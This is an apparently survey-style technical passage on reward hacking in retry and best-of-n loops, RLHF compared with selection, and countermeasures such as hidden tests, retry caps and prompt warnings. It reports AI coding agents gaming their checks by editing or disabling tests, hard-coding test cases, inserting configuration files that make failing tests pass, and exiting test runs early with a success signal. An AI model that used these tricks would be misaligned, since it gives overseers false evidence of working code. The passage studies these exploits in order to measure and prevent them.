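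AlphaEvolve solved a narrower problem than the one in its instructions on a tiling question from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers prompted it for a method that worked on square grids of every size, but the evaluator tested only sizes that were perfect squares, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for every perfect square, but its results for other sizes were inconsistent. The researchers chose the test sizes themselves, so they weren't misled. The case shows that describing the full problem to the model doesn't help much if the evaluator rewards success on only part of it.

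*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) also reports perfect scores that turned out to come from weak tests or faults in the scoring. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to look for a quantity that always decreases during a certain geometric procedure. Their most time-consuming job was revising the tests and scoring rules until they matched the mathematical goal.

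Even if misstated problems are rare, they can make up a large share of a loop's successes. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 formal statements of unsolved problems, and 20 of them are easy because they were misstated. If a loop proves 90% of the easy statements and 2% of the others, it will return 18 proofs of misstated problems and about 20 of correctly stated ones. Every proof is valid, but almost half are of misstated problems. This share grows as the correctly stated problems get harder, just as the share of false positives grows when correct programs are rarer.

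This weakness is still much easier to manage than a poor test suite, because a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. A mathematician also has to check the statement only once, however many attempts the loop makes.

### Cheating over repeated runs

The case reports come mostly from researchers who were building or testing search systems. People who use ordinary coding agents can also run them in loops, and a cheating rate that looks low for a single run can then matter a lot. Suppose an agent cheats in a hypothetical 4% of its runs. If each run is independent and has the same chance of cheating, the chance of at least one cheating run in 20 is 1 − (1 − 0.04)²⁰ ≈ 56%. It would be 18% at a rate of 1% and 88% at a rate of 10%.

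The assumption about independence may be badly wrong. If the 4% is an average over 25 tasks, it could mean that the agent cheats in 4% of runs on every task, or that it always cheats on one task and never on the other 24. In the second case, 20 attempts at a randomly chosen task would include a cheating run only 4% of the time, because retrying wouldn't change the agent's behavior. If each attempt starts afresh, any variation between tasks brings the chance of at least one cheating run in 20 attempts below 56%.

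A loop that shows the agent its earlier failures could push the chance above 56%, because results on the contest problems that Gabor and colleagues used suggest that agents cheat more when honest work keeps failing.

Even if one of the 20 runs involves cheating, the loop may not return it, because the loop may stop at an earlier accepted answer or the cheating may fail the test. Suppose that the 4% rate applies to every run and that cheating always passes. If half of the honest runs also pass, cheating accounts for 8% of the answers the loop returns. If only 1% of honest runs pass, it accounts for 81%. Best-of-20 selection returns a cheating answer 56% of the time if cheating runs always outscore honest ones. If the verifier rejects all cheating, the loop returns none of it, however many attempts it makes.

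## Choosing outputs compared with training on outcomes

The loops described so far use a score only to choose among answers. A developer could instead use the same score to train the model. With human judgments, developers usually do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model supplies the reward. Both selection and training can lead to reward hacking, and AI safety researchers disagree about which is safer.

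### Correlations that training can break

In *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, Buck Shlegeris (2022) wrote that RLHF didn't seem worse than prompting or filtering, and that he had heard no compelling argument to the contrary. A commenter called davidad argued that it is worse than filtering because people who rate answers make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an impressive fabrication to "I don't know". In ordinary text, answers that look well reasoned are more often sound, and a model trained to predict text preserves some of this correlation. RLHF pushes the model to break the correlation, because an answer can earn the reward just by looking well reasoned. Filtering finished answers leaves the correlation in place, so the answers that pass are more likely to be sound.

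Another commenter, Erik Jenner, illustrated the difference with two normally distributed variables that are positively but imperfectly correlated. Let X be an answer's score and Y its true quality. A loop can draw 1,000 pairs and keep the one with the highest X, or a developer can change the distribution so that a single draw typically has an X that high.

Jenner gave no figures, but suppose that both variables have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is 0.5. The highest of 1,000 scores averages 3.24. Expected quality is half the score, so the selected answer's quality averages 1.62. If training instead adds 3.24 to every score, the average score rises as much as it does under selection, but quality doesn't improve. Jenner's point was that a parameter update can destroy a correlation, which selection can't do. He was unsure which kind of change RLHF makes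 in practice.

Sam Marks described how this could happen inside a model. His hypothetical model blends three abilities, which produce answers that are both true and persuasive, only true, or only persuasive. If training rewards persuasiveness and can change only the blend, the model ends up using only its most persuasive ability. If that is the third, truthfulness drops to zero. Selecting persuasive answers from the original blend would have raised truthfulness, because some of them come from the first ability. Marks didn't put much weight on the example. Best-of-n does no harm in it but can also reduce quality in real experiments, so something else must cause at least some of the observed failures.

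Selection has two other advantages. Best-of-n can raise an answer's probability by at most a factor of n, so extremely rare behaviour stays rare. Selection also doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer who discovers a fault in the score can replace the score, and the fault won't affect later answers. A model trained on the faulty score would keep what it had learned even after the score was replaced.

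### The same faulty score

Selection may seem safer only because people don't do much of it. Jenner suggested that nobody filters hard enough to get answers that raters like as much as a fine-tuned model's. A commenter, LawrenceC, pointed out that reinforcement learning routinely finds text more than 30 nats from what the base model would normally write. Matching this with best-of-n would take about e³⁰, or ten trillion, samples. LawrenceC argued that choosing the best of that many samples would not clearly be safe either.

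Both methods lead to bad answers if those answers score highest. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calculated an example with five possible answers. When the score overrated two rare, poor answers, best-of-n raised average quality from 0.31 to a peak of 0.68 and then lowered it towards 0.10. An idealized form of reinforcement learning peaked at 0.67 and had fallen to 0.40 at the strongest setting tested. When the score overrated the most common answer, which was worthless, both methods reduced quality from the start, and the limit on rare behaviour gave no protection. Wahi concludes that neither method is safer in general, because the result depends on which answers the score misjudges.

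Shlegeris also argued that a weaker method can be the more dangerous choice. If RLHF gets more useful work out of a model than prompting does, developers can reach a given level of performance with a less capable model, which may be less able to cause harm. He made this argument about prompting, but it also applies to selection when selection is the weaker method, which the WebGPT results showed is not always the case.

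A score can also suit one method better than the other. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n but can do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

The two methods become much more alike if training penalizes the model for moving away from its base distribution. The objective is then the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base distribution, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best possible result has a simple form:

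q(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here p(y) is again the base probability of answer y, r(y) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is a Bayesian update with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

A retry loop draws exact samples from the distribution that the training aims for if its verifier accepts answer y with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) describes this as a known result. A small β makes acceptance rare, so the loop may need an impractical number of attempts.

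In Jenner's example, this kind of training would preserve the correlation. The table compares three ways of raising the average score to 3.24, using the same invented figures.

| Method | Average score | Average quality | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.9 |
| Training that raises only the score | 3.24 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Ideal training with a KL penalty | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

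Breaking the correlation requires extra divergence, so a KL penalty discourages it. Shlegeris relied on this result in his reply to davidad. He argued that nobody could say which of the two methods would do more harm at a given score without knowing how the score and true quality are related. He didn't claim that the methods give identical results.

LawrenceC gave a case where choosing outputs and training on outcomes produce different results. Suppose a million ordinary sentences have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one nonsensical sentence has a reward of 100,000. A loop that accepts any reward above 99 ignores how far the reward exceeds 99, so it returns the nonsensical sentence about once in 10,000 times. The penalized training objective weights sentences exponentially by reward, so β would have to be above roughly 7,200 to keep the nonsensical sentence below half of all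 outputs. With a penalty that strong, the best ordinary sentence would gain only 1.4% in probability relative to the worst.

Real training may not reach the ideal distribution. Paul Christiano noted that the model in Marks's example can't represent the distribution that conditioning would produce, which is why training and selection give different results there. Korbak and colleagues say that without a penalty, the optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring answers, even if the reward is perfectly accurate. This loss of variety can also weaken later selection. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses the finding that best-of-n with a large n works less well after a model has been trained with reinforcement learning.

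The penalty may matter less in practice than in theory. Gao and colleagues found that it affected true quality much as stopping training early does. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably raising the gold score. They warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

### Measured differences

Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning in experiments with a gold reward model. At the same proxy score, the two methods produced fairly similar gold scores. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but its gold score later reached a higher peak than best-of-n's.

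The methods differed greatly in how far they moved from the base distribution. Reinforcement learning moved much further, because each update starts from the previous one. Its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The gold score under reinforcement learning followed the formula

R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the strength of the penalty). Best-of-n has β·d in place of β·log d, so its gold score rises and falls over a much shorter distance.

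More divergence doesn't have to mean more reward hacking. Some changes to a model increase divergence without affecting either score, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely answers, one of which scores too high. One shift of 0.28 nats lowers the probability of the overrated answer from 33% to 15%, while another of only 0.013 nats raises it to 40%.

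Both sides of the 2022 dispute cited these results. Shlegeris pointed to the similar relation between proxy and gold scores, and LawrenceC pointed to the greater divergence. Davidad objected that the experiment left out the gap that worried him most, the one between a person's quick approval and the judgment a research group would reach with unlimited time.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also found similar behaviour in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers each. Under both best-of-n and the exponential formula above, the highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so the amount of preference data limited both methods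 in much the same way.

This experiment compares selection with the ideal result of reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues calculated that ideal result by reweighting the same stored answers, not by training a model on the proxy scores, so the experiment would not show any damage from the training process itself.

### Accepted answers as training data

Developers often combine the methods by training a model on the answers a loop has accepted. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the standard procedure, called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a verifier scores them, and the developer keeps only the highest-scoring ones, typically those the verifier marks as correct. Ordinary training on these answers then makes the model more likely to write them. The developer can repeat the process with the updated model.

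Training on the selected outputs changes the model's weights, so the verifier's mistakes affect the weights too. In the earlier example of hard-coded functions, 10 of every 11 training examples for that task would be hard-coded.

Repeated training on accepted answers can also make a rare exploit common. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model cheats in 1% of attempts, that cheating always passes, and that honest work passes 60% of the time. A retry loop returns a cheating answer about 1.7% of the time, and that rate doesn't change with use. But if each round of training teaches the model to cheat as often as the accepted answers did, and honest work doesn't improve, the odds of cheating grow by a factor of 1.67 per round. After ten rounds, the model cheats in 63% of attempts. If honest work passed 99% of the time, the model would cheat in only 1.1% of attempts after ten rounds.

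The verifier can also skew the training data toward easier problems. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programs that had passed tests written by another model. Requiring two passed tests instead of one improved the trained model's success rate by three percentage points, but requiring more than two lowered it. The additional tests had removed a disproportionate number of hard problems, partly because some of the tests were faulty. The researchers conclude that this process filters for simplicity and agreement with the verifier as well as correctness.

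Rejection-sampling fine-tuning still differs from full reinforcement learning. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared it with GRPO, a common method that scores a group of answers to the same prompt and favours those that beat the group's average. GRPO's success rate was 10.9 percentage points higher than that of one round of fine-tuning on correct answers. Three rounds, each using samples from the latest model, closed 3.2 points of that gap. GRPO also learns from failed answers and draws new samples far more often. The study measured only performance on the intended task, so it doesn't show how far rejection-sampling fine-tuning shares GRPO's tendency to amplify exploits.

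### A small share of hacked examples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a few exploits pass the filter. Its task comes from a number game in which the player combines a set of numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the file containing the test, so it can solve the problem or cheat, for example by making the test always pass. The researchers could check the arithmetic separately, so they knew exactly which passing answers were false.

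Researchers collected 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of those were cheats, which o4-mini sometimes wrote when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers trained smaller models on this filtered set and then applied reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded passing the test.

After the first stage, the models almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B rose to between 80% and 90%, then exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Honest performance got worse as cheating increased. The models had learned the exploit by imitating the accepted answers, but reinforcement learning made it their usual response.

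Two further tests support this explanation. When the researchers removed the cheats from the filtered set and repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly. They also trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Cheating began latest with the 5% sets. One model eventually cheated about 80% of the time with all three shares. In the other two, cheating levelled off at 19% and 40% with the 5% sets, and between 45% and 52% with the others.

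Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated, even after training on the contaminated set, but two of the eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning learned to cheat without seeing hacked examples. One of these changed the target number to match an expression it could compute, whereas Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the test. The examples seem to have taught both a tendency to cheat and a particular way of doing it.

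The tendency carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval problems, the share of passing programs that a model judge classed as cheating rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The models cheated in a different way on these problems, mostly by hard-coding the visible test cases. The judge's agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial, so these rates are less certain than those from the number game.

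*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same environment with 10% hacked demonstrations and also found that reinforcement learning on the test result quickly led the model to exploit the test. Both studies used one artificial task where cheating took a single edit. They show that a small amount of contamination can be enough to cause this behavior, but they don't establish that it usually is.

### Exploits that spread without training

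A system can accumulate exploits without any change to its weights if accepted answers go into later prompts. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first trained coding agents that learned to manipulate their tests. They then gave other agents, as reference material, programs that the first agents had written for different tasks and that had passed the tests.

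One exploit added a configuration file that made failing tests appear to pass. After seeing ten reference submissions from an agent that used it, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its own submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%. The rate was 17% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Most of the open models tested rarely cheated, possibly because some couldn't reproduce the exploit.

In a further experiment, each agent in a chain passed its accepted programs to the next, and only the first agent had learned the exploit in training. Across the full set of tasks, honest programs generally diluted the exploit. On hard tasks, where honest programs passed less often, the exploit persisted in several chains after the first agent had left.

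Instructions can also retain whatever raises a score. In a case Wahi reports, a revision added a model judge's preferred vocabulary to the prompt. The judge's pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23% to 80%, but the system became no more precise at its actual task of identifying defects.

### Whether the trained model stays myopic

Training on accepted answers can undo MONA's protection. In the earlier example, a MONA-trained model wrote weak tests in 10% of all attempts but in half of the accepted ones. If the model learned to match the accepted attempts, and its code still passed each kind of test as often as before, weak tests would make up 90% of accepted attempts in the next round and 99% in the round after that.

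Each training step only teaches the model to predict the next token, but the final result determines which attempts it learns from. The first step of an attempt therefore becomes more likely because of its effect on a later one. The same happens in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves this for whole sequences of an agent's actions, where the ideal result reweights complete episodes by their total reward. If the verifier measures something that happens after the episode, such as whether a customer renews a year later, training on the accepted answers extends the objective beyond the episode too.

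The training is then no longer myopic, but the model's reasoning might still be. It could write weak tests out of habit, without working out that they will make it easier for its code to pass. Davidad thought reinforcement learning was more likely than next-token prediction to produce forward-looking behaviour, because it credits earlier actions for later results. Fine-tuning on accepted episodes falls between the two, since it keeps the prediction objective but selects the training text by its outcome.

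None of the experiments described here measured this directly. The cheating in *Countdown-Code* takes place within a single answer, so even a fully myopic model could learn it, and Khalifa and colleagues leave exploits that span many turns to future research. A direct test could offer a model choices like the button in *Open Problems with Myopia*, which bring a gain now and a larger loss in a later episode. The model would face these choices before and after training on accepted answers. To distinguish habit from foresight, the choices would have to be unlike any in the training data, and the model would need to know when the loss would occur.

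## Tests of countermeasures

A developer who wants to keep a loop but reduce reward hacking can change how the loop chooses among answers, how many attempts it makes, or what it checks. Each remedy requires extra data or loses some good answers. If the developer adds a check, the loop also selects for answers that pass it.

### Changing the selection rule

#### Stopping at a tuned n

If quality rises and then falls as n grows, the simplest remedy is to stop at the peak. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, estimates the peak from a sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a trusted score. It converts each proxy score to a rank u and solves for the n at which average quality stops changing:

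∫ Q(u) · (1 + n·log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

Here Q(u) is again the average quality of answers with rank u. The factor 1 + n·log u is positive only for ranks above e^(−1/n), so the equation balances the quality of the highest-scoring answers against that of the rest. At n = 64, only about the top 1.5% of answers rank that high, or about 15 in a sample of 1,000. This share shrinks as n grows, so the estimate becomes less certain.

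The calibration happens only once, so the trusted score can come from a model judge that is too expensive to run on every answer. In that case, the judge's mistakes carry over into the tuned n. Choosing n by its results on the sample is also a form of selection, but it can't overfit much because n is the only setting being chosen.

#### Softening the choice

Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ·score). At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, and at very large λ the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n. For a fixed λ, the output approaches the optimal distribution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β = 1/λ as n grows, so beyond a certain point extra samples add almost no selection.

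Khalaf and colleagues tried this in their artificial test, where the score was misleading only for the top 5% of answers. With a tuned λ, true reward was about 10% higher than under ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. With trained proxies, true reward under the soft rule reached the peak and stayed there.

Best-of-Poisson, from the same paper, draws a random number of answers (one plus a Poisson variable) and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It has one setting instead of two, and its divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average proxy score. True reward can still rise and then fall as the setting changes, so it needs tuning too.

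Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, likewise found that softening helps most when the reward model is poor. In their analysis, the worst-case loss under ordinary best-of-n grows with the reward model's largest error on any answer. Without over-optimization, the soft rule has no better guarantee than ordinary best-of-n, and with an accurate reward model, softening mostly means passing over the best answer.

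#### Limiting distance from the base distribution

In ordinary best-of-n, n controls both how widely the loop searches and how far it trusts the score. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which aims for the distribution

q(y) = p(y) · max(0, (score(y) − c) / β)

The developer sets β, and the cut-off c is the value that makes the probabilities add up to one. The algorithm first estimates c from n samples. Each sample in a second set then gets a weight of (score − c)/β, or zero if its score is below c, and the algorithm goes through the set, accepting each sample with probability proportional to its weight. However large n becomes, no answer's probability can rise by more than a factor of about R/β, where R is the highest possible score.

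Huang and colleagues prove that this method is better than best-of-n in the worst case. If the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers is ε, average quality under best-of-n can fall short of a good comparison model's by 1/n + ε√n, leaving out constants. The first term comes from searching too little and the second from reward hacking. Even with the best n, the shortfall is about ε^(2/3), while their method reduces it to about ε. For an error of 0.001, the shortfall is about 0.01 with best-of-n and 0.001 with their method.

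Their experiments show a smaller advantage. With Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 answers, the clearest gain came with OASST, the weakest reward model, on GSM8K. The new method raised accuracy by 0.9% over a single answer, whereas best-of-n lowered it by 5.6%. With the stronger Llama-RM, the two methods were almost equal on all three tests. The comparison also favoured the new method, because the researchers tuned β but fixed n at 8,192.

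#### Why two proofs about best-of-n seem to disagree

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves an optimal win rate, up to a logarithmic factor. Win rate is the probability that the returned answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the base model, with ties counting as half. They define the reward model's error ε as how often it misjudges which of two ordinary answers is better.

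Their bound on the loss in win rate has two parts. One shrinks as n grows, because the loop finds better answers. The other is roughly n·ε, because a larger n gives the loop more chances to find answers that the reward model misjudges. No method that only draws samples and reads their scores can do much better in general, but the second part keeps growing with n, so too large an n can still lead to reward hacking.

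This is consistent with the results of Huang and colleagues, who measured average reward. Their worst cases involve rare answers with very large differences in reward, which can change the average a lot but barely affect how often one answer beats another. When answers are either right or wrong, win rate and average reward are equivalent, and both papers find that a tuned best-of-n is close to optimal. Huang and colleagues used right-or-wrong questions in all their main experiments, and they think this is why their method often showed no significant advantage.

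The choice of measure depends on what is at stake. A system that gives a slightly better answer 99 times in 100 and a ruinous one once has an excellent win rate. When ruinous answers are the concern, average reward or a direct check of the worst cases is a better measure.

Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that doesn't need a limit on n. It draws n answers and returns one at random from the top n/M, where the developer chooses M. With n = 1,000 and M = 10, it picks from the 100 highest scorers. As n grows, its behavior approaches that of a retry loop whose pass mark admits one answer in M. The error term becomes M·ε, which doesn't depend on n, and the only term that does is 1/n, which shrinks as n grows.

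This guarantee never gets worse as n grows, but actual quality can still fall if M is too large. The guarantee is also weak when the reward model is mediocre. If the model misorders one pair in six, M·ε reaches one half at M = 3. The guarantee is then no better than random choice, since a randomly chosen answer wins half of its comparisons.

#### Marking down unusual answers

The "caution" method of Yu and colleagues lowers the scores of unusual answers before best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answer. They train a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. The network predicts badly when an answer is unlike its training data, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the answer's score.

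The table shows accuracy with 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OASST as the reward model. The researchers trained the network only on GSM8K problems.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most ordinary-looking answer worked best on the two harder tests. The penalty therefore can't correct a score that has become misleading, and a developer should test whether the score helps at all.

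Caution moved the wrong laundry answer described earlier from first to 996th out of 1,000. Yu and colleagues attributed the drop partly to the answer's formatting. A larger network that predicted the reward model's representations more accurately gave slightly worse results, because it also predicted them well for unusual answers.

Yu and colleagues consider the method of Huang and colleagues too conservative because it limits all unusual answers equally, including good ones. Adam Block co-wrote both papers and the win-rate paper. Caution has a similar drawback, since it also marks down good answers that look unlike the training data. That matters little for school mathematics but could defeat the purpose of a search for new algorithms. If the loop selects strongly on the reduced score, the remaining errors will be wrong answers that look ordinary.

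#### The rules compared on one example

The earlier example with answers A, B and C shows how these rules differ. A is good and common, B is mediocre and common, and C is poor, rare and slightly overrated. The figures are calculated from the probabilities and scores in that example.

| Selection rule | Average quality |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n, unlimited n | 0.40 |
| Best-of-n, stopped at n = 4 | 0.84 |
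| Soft best-of-n with λ = 30, unlimited n | 0.86 |
| Random choice from the top half, unlimited n | 0.88 |
| InferenceTimePessimism with β = 0.06, unlimited n | 0.88 |
| Best-of-n with C's score lowered by 0.05, unlimited n | 0.90 |

Every setting in the table suits the example. With λ = 300, the soft rule falls to 0.43, and a random choice from the top 2% always returns C. The gentler rules make it safe to draw more samples, but deciding how far to trust the score still requires some answers of known quality.

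### Changing the budget

#### Caps and giving up

A cap on retries helps most on hard tasks. The table uses the same verifier as before, which accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones.

| Chance that one attempt is correct | Result with at most 5 attempts | Result with at most 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% correct, 2% wrong | 98% correct, 2% wrong |
| 1 in 20 | 22% correct, 8% wrong | 72% correct, 28% wrong |
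| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% correct, 10% wrong | 4% correct, 84% wrong |

In the remaining cases the loop returns nothing. On the hardest task, lowering the cap from 100 to 5 avoids 74 wrong answers per 100 runs and loses fewer than four correct ones. On the middle task, it avoids 19 wrong answers but loses 51 correct ones.

Extra attempts at a given task add correct and wrong answers in a fixed ratio, about 2.6 correct answers for each wrong one on the middle task and one correct answer for every 20 wrong ones on the hardest. A developer who could recognize the hardest tasks in advance would often do best to skip them. A cap on attempts is a crude substitute for that knowledge, because easy tasks usually finish before they reach the cap and it mainly stops the harder ones.

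A loop that reaches its cap can return nothing or ask a person for help. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested a version in which the agent could decide to stop. They altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a program could pass only by cheating. On altered SWE-bench tasks, they told agents to request human intervention if they found an error in the task. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on the original tasks. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

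Zhong and colleagues also measured the effect of letting agents submit several times with feedback on failed tests. On average across the models they tested, this raised the success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the altered tasks from 33% to 38%. Limiting agents to one submission would therefore have reduced cheating by five percentage points and success on the original tasks by three.

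Newer evidence suggests a cap won't stop most cheating within an attempt. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three Claude models on impossible tasks from the same benchmark and examined 55 cheats, most of them by Claude Sonnet 5.5. In 16 cases, the agent had written a special case for the faulty test before running any tests. The median cheat came at the fourth turn, and the number of failed test runs beforehand did not distinguish cheats from honest attempts.

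This conflicts with the idea that agents cheat mainly after repeated failure. However, Ghosh chose this analysis after the experiment, and it covers a narrow set of tasks. A cap would still limit selection, because with fewer attempts the loop is less likely to produce a cheat that passes.

#### Planning from a pilot

Iyengar built SPLIT, a planner that allocates a fixed budget. The developer first collects a pilot sample, typically 8 to 64 answers per task, with labels showing which answers are correct and which the verifier accepts. SPLIT estimates how difficulty varies, how often the verifier errs, and how often different models fail on the same tasks. It then uses the success formula to compare plans, including which models to sample, how many answers to draw and how many times to call the verifier.

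On tasks outside the pilot, SPLIT's plans fell 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points short of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule that Iyengar tested lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. For example, always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, because a small budget was too small for even one of its answers, while three answers from a smaller model would have succeeded 36% of the time.

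How strict the judge should be also depended on the number of attempts allowed. On SWE-bench Verified, a language model judged patches written by a coding agent. When the agent had only one attempt, rejecting every patch rated below 0.5 lowered the share of resolved problems from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent could not try again. SPLIT used no judge for one attempt, a lenient pass mark for two and a stricter one for four or more.

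This result depends on how Iyengar counts success. A wrong patch and no patch both score zero, so withholding wrong patches doesn't improve the score. A developer who would rather have no patch than a wrong one should include a penalty for wrong patches in the plan, which could make the strict filter the better choice even for one attempt.

Because the planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted success, it can select for errors in its own predictions. Iyengar proves that the resulting loss grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of plans. For a typical experiment, with 13 plans and 140 tasks in all, the proven limit of 60 points is too loose to be useful, but the measured loss was below one point. An unrepresentative pilot is a larger danger. When Iyengar used the oldest systems in a collection to predict the success of newer ones, small pilots gave predictions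 that were far too low. If the labels come from weak tests, the planner will optimize for those tests.

On CodeContests, stopping at the first accepted answer also cost 5% to 25% less than drawing the full number of samples, with about the same success rate. Spending the savings on unsolved tasks raised the success rate by about half a percentage point. The gain was small because no model could solve most of the problems.

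### Changing the verifier or the workspace

#### Fresh tests at acceptance

The lookup-table compiler in SpecBench passed none of the held-out tests, so running one before acceptance would have led to its rejection. The agent must not have access to such a test. In Ghosh's setup, the harness copies the agent's files only after the agent's container has stopped, then runs the hidden tests on the copy in new containers.

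The benefit depends on how many false positives the new tests catch and on what the loop does after rejecting an answer. The results below are for the hardest task in the earlier table, with up to 100 attempts, and assume that the new tests catch 90% of the wrong answers that the visible tests accept.

| Procedure | Correct | Wrong | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tests only | 4% | 84% | 12% |
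| One final check, with no retry if it fails | 4% | 8% | 87% |
| Retry until an answer passes both | 9% | 17% | 74% |

Either way of using the new tests raises the share of returned programs that are correct from a twentieth to about a third. Retrying against the new tests doubles the number of both correct and wrong programs. It also means that every returned program has passed those tests, so the developer needs a third set to measure how good the programs are.

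The table assumes that attempts are independent. If the agent learns why it failed, or is tested on the same hidden suite many times, it can start to fit its programs to those tests too. Writing fresh tests for each acceptance and reporting only the final verdict slows this down. The new tests must also differ in kind from the old ones. For example, new lists of integers would never expose the earlier function that wrongly converted every number to an integer.

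#### Hidden and read-only tests

Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests from the agent, which reduced cheating to nearly zero but also lowered honest performance. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and prevented agents from editing the tests. This worked best for models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by changing the tests. Agents could still cheat in other ways, such as writing a special case for each test input.

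All 55 cheats in Ghosh's study used special cases in the program itself rather than edited tests, so making the tests read-only would have stopped none of them.

A program can also interfere with a test it can't edit if both run in the same process. Hu and colleagues describe programs that end the test run early with a success signal, and programs that return an object that compares as equal to whatever the test expects. Their stricter checker runs the program in a separate process and compares the outputs itself. This blocks such tricks with little effect on legitimate programs, but because the checker uses the same test inputs, it would still accept hard-coded answers.

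Richer visible tests and limits on which code the model may edit, both discussed earlier, are further options of this kind.

#### A warning in the prompt

The easiest change to make to the workspace is adding a sentence of text. Ghosh gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same 60 impossible tasks with different additions to its instructions.

| Added sentence | Tasks on which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
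| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not write special cases for tests | 1 |

Success on the original, solvable tasks didn't change measurably. Zhong and colleagues found a similar effect with longer instructions. Telling GPT-5 to stop and explain any faulty tests instead of fitting its code to them reduced cheating on one set of tasks from more than 85% to 1%. For o3, the rate fell only to 33%.

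The warning changes what the model tends to produce, but not how the loop selects among attempts. On an impossible task, only a cheat can pass the tests, so a loop that retries until they pass can return nothing else. If each attempt independently had an 8 in 60 chance of cheating, ten attempts would produce at least one cheat 76% of the time. With a 1 in 60 chance, the figure would be 15%. The warning works much better when the loop also has a low limit on retries.

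#### A second agent that inspects programs

To keep exploits from spreading through an evolutionary search, the Vesper system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* has a second agent read each program after scoring. If this agent decides that the program exploits the scorer, the search can't use it as a parent.

The researchers tested Vesper on fitting 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. The best known total is about 2.636. Each condition had two runs of 40 million tokens. The table covers the conditions in which agents couldn't consult a database of earlier attempts.

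| Model writing the programs | Inspection | Programs per run | Share flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
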